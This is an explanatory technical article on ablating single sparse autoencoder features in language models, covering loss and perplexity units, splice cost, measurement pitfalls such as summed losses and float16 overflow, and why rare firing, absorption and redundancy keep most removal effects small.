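# Removing single features from sparse autoencoders: why most barely change a language model's loss and a few could break it

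## What is measured when one feature is removed?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it turns text into predictions. The SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, chosen from thousands or millions. Researchers call these directions features, and many have a recognizable subject, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. To test whether the model uses a feature, researchers delete it, run the rest of the model and measure how much worse the predictions get. Deleting most features barely changes the predictions, but deleting a few makes them clearly worse. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes a feature in GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, whose removal raised the model's perplexity (a measure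 of how badly it predicts) by 17 percent.

### Loss, nats and perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability assigned to the token that actually comes next. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these losses over all positions in a test text, measured in nats.

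If a model gives the right token probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 in three predictions, the losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91 nats, and their mean is 2.30. Perplexity is e raised to the mean loss. Here it is 10, the same as if the model had guessed evenly among ten tokens each time. Adding one nat to the mean loss multiplies perplexity by about 2.72 and divides the geometric mean probability of the right token by the same factor. The 17 percent rise in GPT-2's perplexity is therefore a rise of ln 1.17, or about 0.16 nats, in mean loss.

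### How an SAE rewrites an activation

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token position, and each layer reads this vector and adds to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities. In GPT-2, the vector has 768 numbers and passes through twelve layers.

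An SAE works on the vector x at one chosen layer. Its first half, the encoder, multiplies x by a matrix of weights, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero, which leaves one number z_i for each feature. That number is the feature's activation, and a feature "fires" on a token when its activation there is above zero. The second half, the decoder, holds one direction d_i for each feature, a vector with as many entries as x and usually of length 1. The decoder rebuilds the activation as

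x̂ = b + Σ z_i d_i

where b is a constant vector. There are usually more features than x has dimensions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, went up to 16 million on GPT-4. With that many directions to choose from, the same x has endless decompositions, and the training has to favor those that use few features.

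There are several ways to keep most activations at zero. Bricken and colleagues minimized the squared distance between x and x̂ plus an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the activations. Gao and colleagues point out that this penalty pulls every positive activation toward zero, including those that ought to be large. They preferred a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so that the squared error alone can serve as the training loss. JumpReLU, another common rule, gives each feature its own threshold and lets an activation through unchanged only if it exceeds that threshold. The standard SAE that Delisle and Tan trained on GPT-2 has 3,072 features and a TopK budget of 64, so at most 64 terms of the sum above are nonzero on any token.

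### Where the practice came from

SAE training does not use the model's predictions, so an SAE could in principle learn patterns that exist in text, and therefore in the activations, but that the later layers ignore. Bricken and colleagues raised this worry in 2023 and addressed it with ablation, the removal of a component. They ran a passage through a one-layer transformer up to the layer they had decomposed, set the activation of their Arabic-script feature to zero over the whole passage, and let the rest of the model run. The model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse, while its prediction of a period got better. Because the SAE was trained without those predictions, the result was independent evidence that the model used the feature.

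Rougher versions of the test had appeared on a forum earlier that year. *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream* describes several thousand features in a small model from the open Pythia family. One fired on titles in capitals, and deleting its direction lowered the log-probability of " Of" as the next word by 4, which (if the logarithm is natural) divides the probability by about 55. The author still planned to compare this with baselines. Also in 2023, Cunningham and colleagues used ablation to choose which features to follow when tracing circuits, the chains of features through which a model computes something. Delisle and Tan cite this as a typical use of importance rankings. Gao and colleagues later used single-feature removal as one of their four tests of a whole SAE, checking whether each removal changes only a few logits.

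Much of this early work looked at which tokens a feature's removal affected. Ranking features by their effect on the mean loss also involves removing each feature, but it keeps only one number per feature.

### Removing a feature, step by step

The experimenter runs the model up to the chosen layer, encodes x into activations, sets z_j to zero wherever feature j fires, and decodes. This is zero ablation. Because the decoder is a plain sum, the result is the old reconstruction minus one term:

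x̂ − z_j d_j

The later layers then run on this vector as usual. The ablation effect of feature j is the mean loss after the removal minus the mean loss before it. Some effects are positive, which means that the feature was helping the predictions, and others are negative.

A toy case with three features in two dimensions illustrates the subtraction. Let b = (1, 0), and let the decoder directions be d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0, 1) and d_3 = (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. On some token the activations are 2, 1 and 5. The reconstruction is (1, 0) + (2, 0) + (0, 1) + (3, 4) = (6, 5).

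| Feature removed | Term subtracted | New vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (4, 5) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (6, 4) |
| 3 | (3, 4) | (3, 1) |

Removing a feature moves the vector by a distance equal to that feature's activation. The other activations do not change, because the experimenter does not rerun the encoder. In a TopK SAE with 64 active features, 63 remain, and the feature with the next-largest activation does not replace the removed one.

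The table shows the new vector but not the effect on the loss. Whether (3, 1) harms the predictions more than (6, 4) depends on how the later layers respond to those directions. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a statistical importance test had ranked first barely changed this. Removing the one ranked 23rd, an edit only a quarter as large, raised the probability to 0.403, so the loss on that token fell by 0.14 nats. The example shows that a smaller edit can have a larger effect, but because Guo and colleagues chose it after their main analysis, as an illustration, it doesn't show how often this happens.

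### Two starting points

No SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly. The difference between the activation and its reconstruction, e = x − x̂, is the SAE error term, and there are two ways to handle it when removing a feature.

One way to handle the SAE's reconstruction error is to drop it. The model runs on the reconstruction x̂, and the experimenter compares this run with one on x̂ − z_j d_j. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) do this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. Delisle and Tan also do it when they rank features. Hoang and colleagues explain that the two runs then differ only in whether feature j is present. Comparing x̂ − z_j d_j with the original activation x would mix the effect of removing the feature with the effect of the reconstruction error.

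The experimenter can instead keep the error term by subtracting z_j d_j from the original activation x and comparing the result with x, as Guo and colleagues do. If the original activation in the toy case was (6.2, 4.7), the error term is (0.2, −0.3), and removing feature 3 gives (3.2, 0.7) instead of (3, 1). Both methods subtract (3, 4), but from different starting points.

The two starting points can give different effects only because the later layers and the loss are not linear. Starting from the reconstruction means studying a model that already predicts somewhat worse than the real one. Keeping the error term lets the model start from its normal performance, but the error may hold some of the same information as the deleted feature and so reduce the effect of deleting it. This is a real possibility because the error isn't just noise. Engels and colleagues, whose work Delisle and Tan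 cite, found that much of it is linearly predictable from the activation.

Delisle and Tan provide some indirect evidence on how much this matters. They changed five features at once in GPT-2 to switch its preference between "is" and "are". With features from a filtered importance ranking, the edit succeeded in about 9 percent of cases when they left the error term in place, and in about 34 percent when they edited the reconstruction instead. The reconstruction experiment also used different prompts and another rule for picking the five features, so the starting point may explain only part of the gap. Still, effects measured from the two starting points are not interchangeable.

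### The splice cost

Replacing x with x̂ raises the loss even when no feature is removed. Delisle and Tan call this rise the splice cost. They measured it for SAEs at the middle layer of nine models, on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last column below gives the mean ablation effect of the 50 features with the largest effects in each SAE. All figures are in nats per prediction.

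| Model | Loss of the original model | Splice cost | Mean effect, top 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 0.037 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 0.069 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 0.054 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 0.040 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 0.017 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 0.110 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 0.016 |
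| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 0.018 |

In eight of the nine models, the SAE's inaccuracy raises the loss more than removing an average feature from the top 50 does. The two columns come from different samples of text, so the near tie in Qwen means little. The imbalance is much greater for an ordinary feature, which ranks far lower.

The loss added by splicing in the SAE should therefore be reported beside every ablation effect. An experimenter who subtracted the original GPT-2's loss from the loss after removal would add 0.081 nats to every feature's effect, so even a feature that never fires would seem to matter. The order of the features would stay the same, but the sizes of their effects would be wrong. The loss added by splicing also gives a rough idea of how much the SAE has missed. Removing features can't reveal what the later layers use in the error term, because that information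 lies outside every feature, so this loss is worth measuring even when the experimenter keeps the error term in place.

The unit also matters. A common alternative is the share of the loss "recovered", on a scale where zeroing the whole activation counts as 0 percent and the original model as 100. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor SAE scores well. Their SAE with 16 million features scored 98.2 percent, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions had the loss of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

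### Choices behind every number

Two groups can follow the formula exactly and still measure different things, partly because they may choose different layers. On GPT-2, Gao and colleagues trained their SAEs at layer 8, which is late enough to contain many features but not yet specialized for predicting the next token, while Delisle and Tan used layer 6. Removing a feature at an earlier layer leaves more later layers to be affected by the change.

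Token positions may matter more than anything else on the list, especially the first in each passage, where many models have massive activations (values far larger than the rest). Guo and colleagues never edit the first position. Delisle and Tan include it by default, but they also tested leaving it out of the loss used to rank features in GPT-2. They counted how many of the top 50 features had a close match in a second SAE, trained the same way from a different random seed. Leaving out the first position raised the share from 5.5 percent to 70 percent. The SAEs were the same in both cases, so the change came entirely from which features ranked in the top 50.

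The experimenter must also choose a value to replace the feature's activation. The simplest choice is zero. Other options are the feature's average activation or random draws from its usual values.

The measured effect also depends on the text used. Guo and colleagues used short factual prompts and measured the probability of one answer. Delisle and Tan ranked features on roughly 33,000 tokens of Wikipedia, cut into paragraphs of at most 128 tokens. Short passages make first positions common. In one of their samples, 862 of 65,535 tokens, about 1.3 percent, were at the start of a passage. With passages of 1,000 tokens, the share would have been 0.1 percent, and any damage done only at the first position would have contributed far less to the average. A feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens will probably not fire in a sample of 33,000, and if it doesn't, its measured effect is exactly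 zero. A count of harmless features therefore depends on whether it includes dead features, which hardly ever or never fire. Of the 14,336 features in one SAE that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B, only 5,098 were alive.

Finally, the experimenter can average the change in loss over all tokens or only over those where the feature fires. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens in the work of Bricken and colleagues. If deleting an Arabic feature raised the loss by 2 nats on each of those tokens and changed nothing elsewhere, the average effect would be 2 nats over the Arabic tokens and 0.0026 nats over all tokens. However, the narrower average can miss some of the effect. In a model with several layers, attention carries information from each token to later ones, so removing a feature can worsen predictions at positions where it did not fire.

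## How large is a rise of fifteen nats, and has one been measured?

A rise of fifteen nats in mean loss divides the geometric mean probability of the correct token by e^15, or about 3.3 million. A model with a normal loss of 3 nats would end up at 18, which is worse than guessing uniformly over its vocabulary.

### What ignorance costs

A model with no knowledge can spread its probability evenly over its vocabulary. Its loss on every prediction is then the natural log of the vocabulary size. This is ln 50,257 = 10.8 nats for GPT-2 and about 12.5 nats for the Gemma-2 models, which have vocabularies of roughly 256,000 tokens.

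A slightly better informed model ignores the context but knows how common each token is. Its loss is the entropy of the token frequencies, −Σ p ln p. The exact value depends on the text, but Zipf's law gives an estimate. This is the rule of thumb that the r-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/r. If V is the size of the vocabulary and S = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/V, then token r has probability 1/(rS), and the entropy is

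ln S + (1/S) Σ (ln r)/r

For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, S is 11.4 and the sum is 58.5, which gives 2.43 + 5.13 = 7.6 nats. For 256,000 tokens, the total is 8.5 nats. Real token frequencies follow Zipf's law only roughly, so these are estimates.

| State of the model | Mean loss, 50,257 tokens | Mean loss, 256,000 tokens | Rise from 3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Knows only token frequencies | 7.6 | 8.5 | 4.6 to 5.5 |
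| Guesses uniformly | 10.8 | 12.5 | 7.8 to 9.5 |
| Has risen by fifteen nats | 18 | 18 | 15 |

GPT-2's loss on Wikipedia text is 3.96 nats, so uniform guessing would raise it by even less, 6.9 nats.

At a loss of 18 nats, the right token gets a probability of about 1 in 66 million, roughly 1/1,300 of what uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary would give it. A model can only do this badly by being confidently wrong. Its loss would be 18 nats if, every time, it put 99.92 percent of its probability on one wrong token and spread the other 0.08 percent evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. So a mean rise of fifteen nats is possible in principle, if the damage makes the model repeat one token with near certainty. The damage also has to reach nearly every prediction. If half the predictions stayed intact, the loss on the other half would have to rise by 30 nats on average.

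### What it costs to remove far more than one feature

Published experiments that remove large parts of a model give a sense of how far the loss can rise in practice. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) covers two small models that combine ordinary attention with a second mechanism that carries information along the text using less computation. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the second mechanism is linear attention. Removing it from the whole model raised perplexity from 7.6 to 268,337, a rise of 10.5 nats in loss. The final loss was 12.5 nats, the same as for uniform guessing over 256,000 tokens. Removing ordinary attention instead raised the loss by 4.4 nats. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, removing the second mechanism and removing ordinary attention raised the loss by 4.0 and 1.2 nats, respectively.

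Much smaller edits can do almost as much damage. The largest rise in Delisle and Tan's tables is 8.3 nats, which came when they removed one direction from the output of one MLP in Llama-3.1-8B. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token position separately. The direction was the first principal component (PC1) of the residual stream at the SAE's layer, the direction along which activations vary most. The same kind of edit in Qwen-2.5-7B raised the loss by 7.5 nats. Removing a random direction from the same outputs changed the loss by about 0.001 nats or less, so the damage came from removing PC1 specifically.

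Both edits show that removing one direction can break a model, although neither edit removed an SAE feature. The total losses afterwards were 10.9 and 10.1 nats, close to the loss from random guessing. If removing a single feature raised the loss by fifteen nats, it would therefore do more harm than removing the whole linear-attention mechanism did in Qwen3.5-0.8B.

### No known measurement of fifteen nats

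No known paper or forum post reports a rise of about fifteen nats from removing one SAE feature and names the model, layer and SAE. Researchers may have seen such a rise without publishing it, but nobody can check it without those details. For now, it is a case to explain and shouldn't be treated as an established measurement.

The best systematic evidence comes from Delisle and Tan, who measured effects far smaller than fifteen nats. They trained SAEs on ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. The main experiments used TopK SAEs with 64 active features, trained on the middle layer. Each SAE had four times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions (2,048 for the smallest model and 32,768 for the largest). They trained each SAE on activations from five million tokens of WikiText-103 and, by default, trained five SAEs per model from different seeds.

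They then removed every live feature in turn, meaning every feature that fired more often than about once in 1,000 tokens of training text, and measured the change in mean loss on articles outside the training sample. Many ablation studies remove only promising candidates, so they could miss a harmful feature that nobody thought to test. This test could still have missed a harmful feature that fired less often than the cutoff. A feature just below the cutoff would fire about 30 times in the text used for ranking, and almost two thirds of the features in one Qwen SAE fell below the cutoff.

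Removing one of the top 50 features raises the loss by an average of 0.016 nats in Gemma-2-2B to 0.110 nats in Qwen-2.5-7B, which is a rise of 1.6 to 11.6 percent in perplexity. The GPT-2 feature whose removal raises perplexity by 17 percent adds 0.16 nats, almost a hundred times less than fifteen.

An average could hide one enormous effect among 49 small ones. The sums of the effects rule this out. In one SAE per model, Delisle and Tan added up the individual effects of the top 50 features:

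| Model | Sum of the 50 largest effects (nats) |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.50 |
| GPT-2 | 4.83 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.38 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.68 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.99 |
| Pythia-70M | 1.86 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.79 |

With thousands of features to rank, the top 50 almost certainly all have positive effects, so no single effect can exceed their sum. If one Qwen feature caused all the damage, removing it would raise the loss by 5.5 nats, but the true maximum is probably much lower. If the 17 percent feature is the most harmful one in GPT-2, at least 31 features must contribute to the total of 4.83 nats.

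The larger effects come mostly from a small group of features whose decoder directions point partly along PC1. When Delisle and Tan excluded this group, which makes up 0.7 to 4 percent of the live features, the mean effect of the top 50 fell from 0.097 to 0.013 nats in GPT-2 and from 0.110 to 0.018 in Qwen, but only from 0.018 to 0.015 in Gemma-2-9B. Across the nine models, removing one of the remaining top features raised the loss by an average of 0.005 to 0.025 nats.

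Removing many features together didn't raise the loss by fifteen nats either. Removing Qwen's top 50 raised it by 5.7 nats. Removing 141 Qwen features chosen for their alignment with PC1 raised it by 7.7, the most for any such group in the nine models. Holding the PC1 part of Qwen's residual stream at its average value, without using an SAE, raised the loss by 5.9 nats. That gives a rough idea of how much removing a single feature might raise the loss if that feature carried all of PC1.

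These results cover one layer per model, fairly small SAEs and one kind of text. An SAE at another layer, or one with millions of features, could contain a feature whose removal raises the loss more. But a mean rise of fifteen nats would be so far outside the measured range that a claim to have found one would need strong evidence.

### How 0.16 and 15 can describe the same feature

Someone who reports a rise of fifteen nats may have measured the same thing as Delisle and Tan but summarized it differently. The table below shows several ways to express the effect of the GPT-2 feature whose mean effect is 0.157 nats.

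| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean over all predictions | 0.157 nats |
| The same mean in bits | 0.23 bits |
| Rise in perplexity, starting from about 57 | about 10 points |
| Sum over one passage of 128 tokens | 20 nats |
| Mean over first positions only, if all the damage is there | about 12 nats |

The easiest way to reach fifteen nats is to sum the loss over a passage instead of averaging it. A passage of 128 tokens contains 127 predictions, so a mean increase of only 0.12 nats per prediction adds up to about fifteen. Common machine-learning libraries can return either the sum or the mean, and a sum could easily be mislabeled as a mean.

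The last row assumes that all the damage from the original top features falls on first-position predictions, which make up about 1.3 percent of the total. Much of it probably does, because leaving those predictions out changes which GPT-2 features rank highest. If all of it did, each first-position prediction would get about 12 nats worse, while the overall mean would rise by only 0.157. Removing a feature could then ruin predictions at one position while barely affecting the rest.

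The loss on a single token can rise by fifteen nats without the model being broken. This happens when the probability of the right token falls from 0.9 to about 0.0000003. If it happens once in a hundred predictions and nothing else changes, the mean loss rises by 0.15 nats.

Other studies don't measure loss at all. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) covers features that respond to one particular token. The experiments removed such features in eight combinations of model and SAE and recorded how far the logit of that token fell, compared with removing other features of similar activation. Logits and nats are easy to confuse because both are on a natural-log scale. If the right token has probability p and only its logit changes, falling by δ, the loss rises by

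δ + ln(1 − p + p e^(−δ))

The same fall in the logit raises the loss less when the model was more confident. A fall of one in the logit raises the loss by almost one nat when p is tiny, by 0.62 nats when p is 0.5, and by only 0.16 nats when p is 0.9.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives an example in which the size of an effect depends on both the unit and the choice of prompts. It tests GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The score is the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. Removing a feature that responds to one name lowered the score by 0.67 on average when that name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Removing fifteen such features at once lowered the average score over all prompts by only 0.38, from 3.71 to 3.33. If only the two names could be the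 answer, a fall between those values would raise the loss by about 0.01 nats. Reports of 0.67 for one feature and 0.01 for fifteen would therefore be consistent.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is easier to confuse with the ablation effect because it is also measured in nats. It compares the model's whole output distribution before and after the removal. It equals the average rise in loss if the next token were drawn from the model's original predictions instead of real text. Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and removing a feature changes this to 0.25 and 0.75. The loss rises by 0.69 nats if the text continues with the first token and falls by 0.41 if it continues with the second. The KL divergence is the average of these two changes, 0.14 nats. KL divergence is never negative, so a feature whose removal improves predictions still gets a positive score.

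*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports KL divergence for 303 removals in Pythia-410M, each pairing one feature with one context. These scores describe changes at particular places where a feature was active, so they aren't comparable to a mean over 33,000 predictions. The baseline can also differ. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares the output after a removal with the output of the model without an SAE. If the ablated model runs on the SAE's reconstruction, the score also includes the effect of the reconstruction error.

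### Overflow and rounding

A very large loss can also be a computing error. To save memory, researchers often run language models in float16, a 16-bit number format that can't hold values above 65,504. A larger result becomes infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives an invalid result that spreads through the rest of the computation. Even an activation of 256 overflows when squared, because the result is 65,536, unless the software switches to a wider format for that step.

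When Delisle and Tan removed Qwen's top 50 features together in float16, the computation overflowed. They repeated the run in bfloat16, which also uses 16 bits but can represent values up to about 10^38, and measured the rise of 5.7 nats. Removing features can push a model into states that never occur in normal use, so a number format that works for the intact model may fail once features are removed.

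Very small probabilities cause a different error. The smallest positive number in float16 is about 6 × 10^(−8), and its negative logarithm is 16.6. If a program stores the probability of the right token in float16, any loss much above 16.6 nats becomes infinite. Programmers sometimes prevent this by adding a small constant, such as 10^(−8), before taking the logarithm. Any probability that was rounded to zero then gives a loss of 18.4 nats, whatever its true value. For a model that starts at 3 nats, this would look like a rise of 15.4. There is no evidence that the fifteen-nat figure arose this way, but the coincidence is a good reason to recompute any such result directly from the logits in 32-bit precision.

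Rounding can obscure very small effects. The bfloat16 format has a wide range but low precision. Between 16 and 32, neighboring values are 0.125 apart. If a model keeps its logits in this format, the rounding error on one prediction can be larger than the mean effect of an important feature. Much of the error cancels over many predictions, but with 33,000 independent errors of this size, the mean would still be uncertain by a few ten-thousandths of a nat. A measured effect that small could be due entirely to rounding.

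## Why does removing most features hardly change the loss?

Outside the group aligned with PC1, even the top-ranked features that Delisle and Tan removed had small effects, and ordinary features rank far below those. Removing most features hardly changes the loss largely because a feature can affect only text in which it fires, and most features fire on few tokens.

### Rare firing

Suppose a feature fires on a share f of all tokens, and removing it costs c nats per firing, counting any damage to later tokens in the same passage. Its ablation effect is then

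effect = f × c

If a feature fires on one token in 10,000 and removing it adds 2 nats of loss each time, its removal raises the mean loss by 0.0002 nats. The top 50 features in GPT-2 average 0.097 nats. To match them, removing the rare feature would have to add 970 nats per firing. Over a passage of 128 tokens, that is an average of 7.6 nats per prediction, a larger increase than replacing GPT-2 with uniform guessing would cause. So a rare feature has almost no chance of ranking high by mean loss, even if the model depends on it completely wherever it fires.

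Such low rates are normal. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* lists several GPT-2 features that each respond to one word and its variants. The feature for "triangle" fires on 0.009 percent of tokens, the one for "Manhattan" on 0.011 percent and the one for "Parks" on 0.024 percent.

Features in larger SAEs fire less often on average. If k of an SAE's n features are active on each token, the average firing rate is k/n. With 64 active features, the average feature fires on one token in 48 in an SAE with 3,072 features, one in 1,024 with 65,536 features, and one in 250,000 with 16 million. A larger SAE trained on the same model will therefore tend to have more features whose removal barely changes the loss.

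Rare firing also makes the measurement noisy. A test set of 32,768 tokens contains about three firings of a feature that fires once in 10,000 tokens. If the firings are independent, there is a 4 percent chance that it contains none, which makes the measured effect exactly zero. If removing the feature raises the loss by an average of 2 nats per firing, with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the measured effect is about 0.00016 nats per token, nearly as large as the true effect of 0.0002. Reducing the error to a tenth of the effect would take about 200 firings, or two million tokens. In practice it would take more, because a word such as "Manhattan" tends to appear many times in a few articles and not at all in the rest.

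There are two ways around this. The experiments on single-token features average the effect only over positions where the feature is active, and they exclude any feature with fewer than five such positions in about 524,000 tokens. Delisle and Tan instead exclude rare features, but even a feature at their cutoff, which fires about once in 1,000 tokens, would raise the average loss by only 0.002 nats if removing it raised the loss by 2 nats wherever it fires.

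### Features that never fire

A dead feature has an ablation effect of exactly zero. Features can die because of how SAEs are trained. In a TopK SAE, each training step adjusts only the features that were among the top k. Bal explains in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) that a feature that stops ranking among the top k is no longer adjusted, so it cannot recover. A feature can also be dead from the first step if its random starting weights give it a low score on all of the training text.

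Gao and colleagues reduced the number of features that stop activating by adding a second training loss. It trains features that have been inactive for a while to reconstruct what the active ones missed. This gives the inactive features a training signal again, but some may stay inactive.

Dead and very rare features can make up most of an SAE, as they did in one of Delisle and Tan's Qwen SAEs. A histogram of the loss changes from removing each feature in that SAE would have a tall spike at or near zero, but much of the spike would result from SAE training and reveal little about Qwen.

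### Weak activations

Most active features are weak, so removing one moves the activation vector only a short distance. *From Correlation to Cause* examines an SAE at layer 9 of GPT-2 in which an average of 87 features are active on each input. The strongest feature accounts for 25 percent of the variance in the model's activation, the strongest ten for 84 percent and the strongest twenty for 95 percent, while the remaining 67 or so account for less than 5 percent. This SAE was trained on 2,000 sentences built from one template, so the variance may be less concentrated in a few features on ordinary text.

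A small change in the activation also has a disproportionately small effect on the mean loss. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the average rise in loss equals the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. For small changes, this is approximately

KL ≈ ½ Var(δ)

where δ is the change in each token's logit and the variance weights each token by its probability. If the logit changes have a standard deviation of 1, the removal costs about 0.5 nats. If they have a standard deviation of 0.1, it costs about 0.005. A logit change one tenth as large therefore has one hundredth of the effect. Real models are not perfectly calibrated, so some of the change in loss stays proportional to the logit change, and this part can be positive or negative.

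Weak activations appear to carry some information that the model uses. An informal experiment on layer 3 of Pythia-70M compared several ways of deleting them, including removing the weakest activations on each token and removing the weakest activations of each feature. The simplest method, setting every activation below one fixed threshold to zero, worked best. It halved the number of active features per token and raised the loss by about 0.08 nats. The reconstruction also became less accurate, but if the weak activations had held only noise that the later layers ignore, the loss would have stayed the same.

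The loss still rose only a little for so many deletions. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs for the same model, removing just one of the top 50 features raises the loss by an average of 0.037 nats. Weak activations seem to carry useful information, but too little to detect when researchers remove one feature at a time.

### Absorption

A feature can also be inactive on tokens that it appears to describe. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified one cause, which they call feature absorption. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word to complete in the same way. They compared the SAE's features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognize first letters from the same activations.

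At layer 3, one of the SAE's roughly 16,000 features seemed to represent "starts with S". It fired on most words beginning with S but not on " short", although the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. Instead, a feature that responds to variants of "short" fired.

The decoder direction of the "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main S feature's. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly the same amount of the S direction to the residual stream. On this token, removing it changed the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other feature did. When Chanin and colleagues took the S component out of the feature's direction and repeated the ablation, the effect was no longer significant, so the feature was supplying the first letter as well as the word.

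Training an SAE for sparsity favors this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, each present with strength 1. Two separate features reconstruct their sum with activations that total 2. A single feature of length 1 that points along the sum reconstructs the same vector equally well with an activation of √2, about 1.41, so the L1 penalty is lower. In a TopK SAE, merging the two features frees one of the k places for another feature.

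Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss when one concept always implies another, and they reproduced absorption in a small simulation. They trained an SAE with four features on data generated from four perpendicular directions. When the directions appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one direction appear only with a second, more common one. The SAE's feature for the common direction stopped firing whenever the rarer direction was present, and its feature for the rarer direction pointed along the sum of the two.

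Absorption lowers the measured effect of general features. Removing the "starts with S" feature leaves the first letter of " short" intact, so the change in loss understates how much the model uses first letters. The rest of the effect is spread across features for individual words, each of which fires too rarely for its removal to visibly change the mean loss.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in SAEs with more features or fewer active at once. They probably undercounted it, because they counted a case only if the main features were completely inactive and one other feature had a much larger ablation effect than the rest. This misses cases in which several features share the absorbed concept. All the evidence comes from a spelling task, so absorption may be more or less common for other concepts.

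### Silent features in a model with known answers

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to compare with the SAE's. Bal avoided this problem by using a toy model that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions. The model learned to represent 22 of the features and dropped the other ten. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on it, each with 128 features. The good one had four features active at a time, and the deliberately degraded one had 13.

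For each of the 22 true features, Bal found the SAE feature with the most similar decoder direction, ignoring sign. Bal then presented each true feature alone in 500 samples and removed its match. In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matches never fired on these samples, so removing them had no effect. In the good SAE, 2 of the 22 never fired.

The 17 silent matches are weaker evidence than the paper's abstract suggests, because most of them must have been poor matches from the start. Only about 11 percent of the true features had a match in the degraded SAE that passed a standard test of similarity, a cosine of at least 0.90. The abstract, however, describes the 17 as 77 percent of the features that passed this test. Bal later retrained both SAEs with a fully repeatable procedure. This time 18 matches passed in the degraded SAE, and 3 of those were silent. The good SAE again had 2 silent matches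 out of 22.

The silent matches in the good SAE come from how the toy model stored its features. To save space, the model stored some pairs of features as opposite directions on the same line, and the SAE learned one feature for each of these lines. An SAE encoder sets negative values to zero, so that feature fires for one member of the pair and never for the other.

True features 1 and 8, for example, pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.9998. One SAE feature matched both almost perfectly, but it fired on every sample of feature 1 and on no sample of feature 8. Setting the SAE feature to a negative value produced feature 8's output, so the direction worked for steering even though removing it had no effect. Better training wouldn't solve this, because it would only align the SAE feature more closely with the line that the two true features share.

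Opposite pairs account for all five silent matches that passed the similarity test in the retrained SAEs. Most of the original 17, however, were silent because other features had higher activations and took all the places in the top k.

Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 with 83 concepts, using eight prompts that contained each concept and eight that did not. Only seven concepts had a matching feature, even with the required cosine lowered to 0.5, and one of those seven features never fired on its concept. With so few cases, the true share of matching features that never fire on their concept could be anywhere from under 1 percent to almost 60 percent. Such a feature can still fire on other text and affect the loss there. The test therefore helps to explain why removing a feature may do nothing on prompts about its supposed subject, but not why the effect over all text would be small.

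### When either of two features is enough

Removing a feature that fires strongly on the right tokens may not change the loss, because another feature can have the same effect on later layers. Suppose the correct next token has a probability of 0.10 when neither of two features is active, and the later layers multiply its odds by e^4, about 55, if at least one is. The probability is then 0.86 when both features are active, and it stays at 0.86 if either one is removed.

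| Features removed | Probability of the right token | Loss (nats) | Ablation effect (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0 |
| First only | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.15 |

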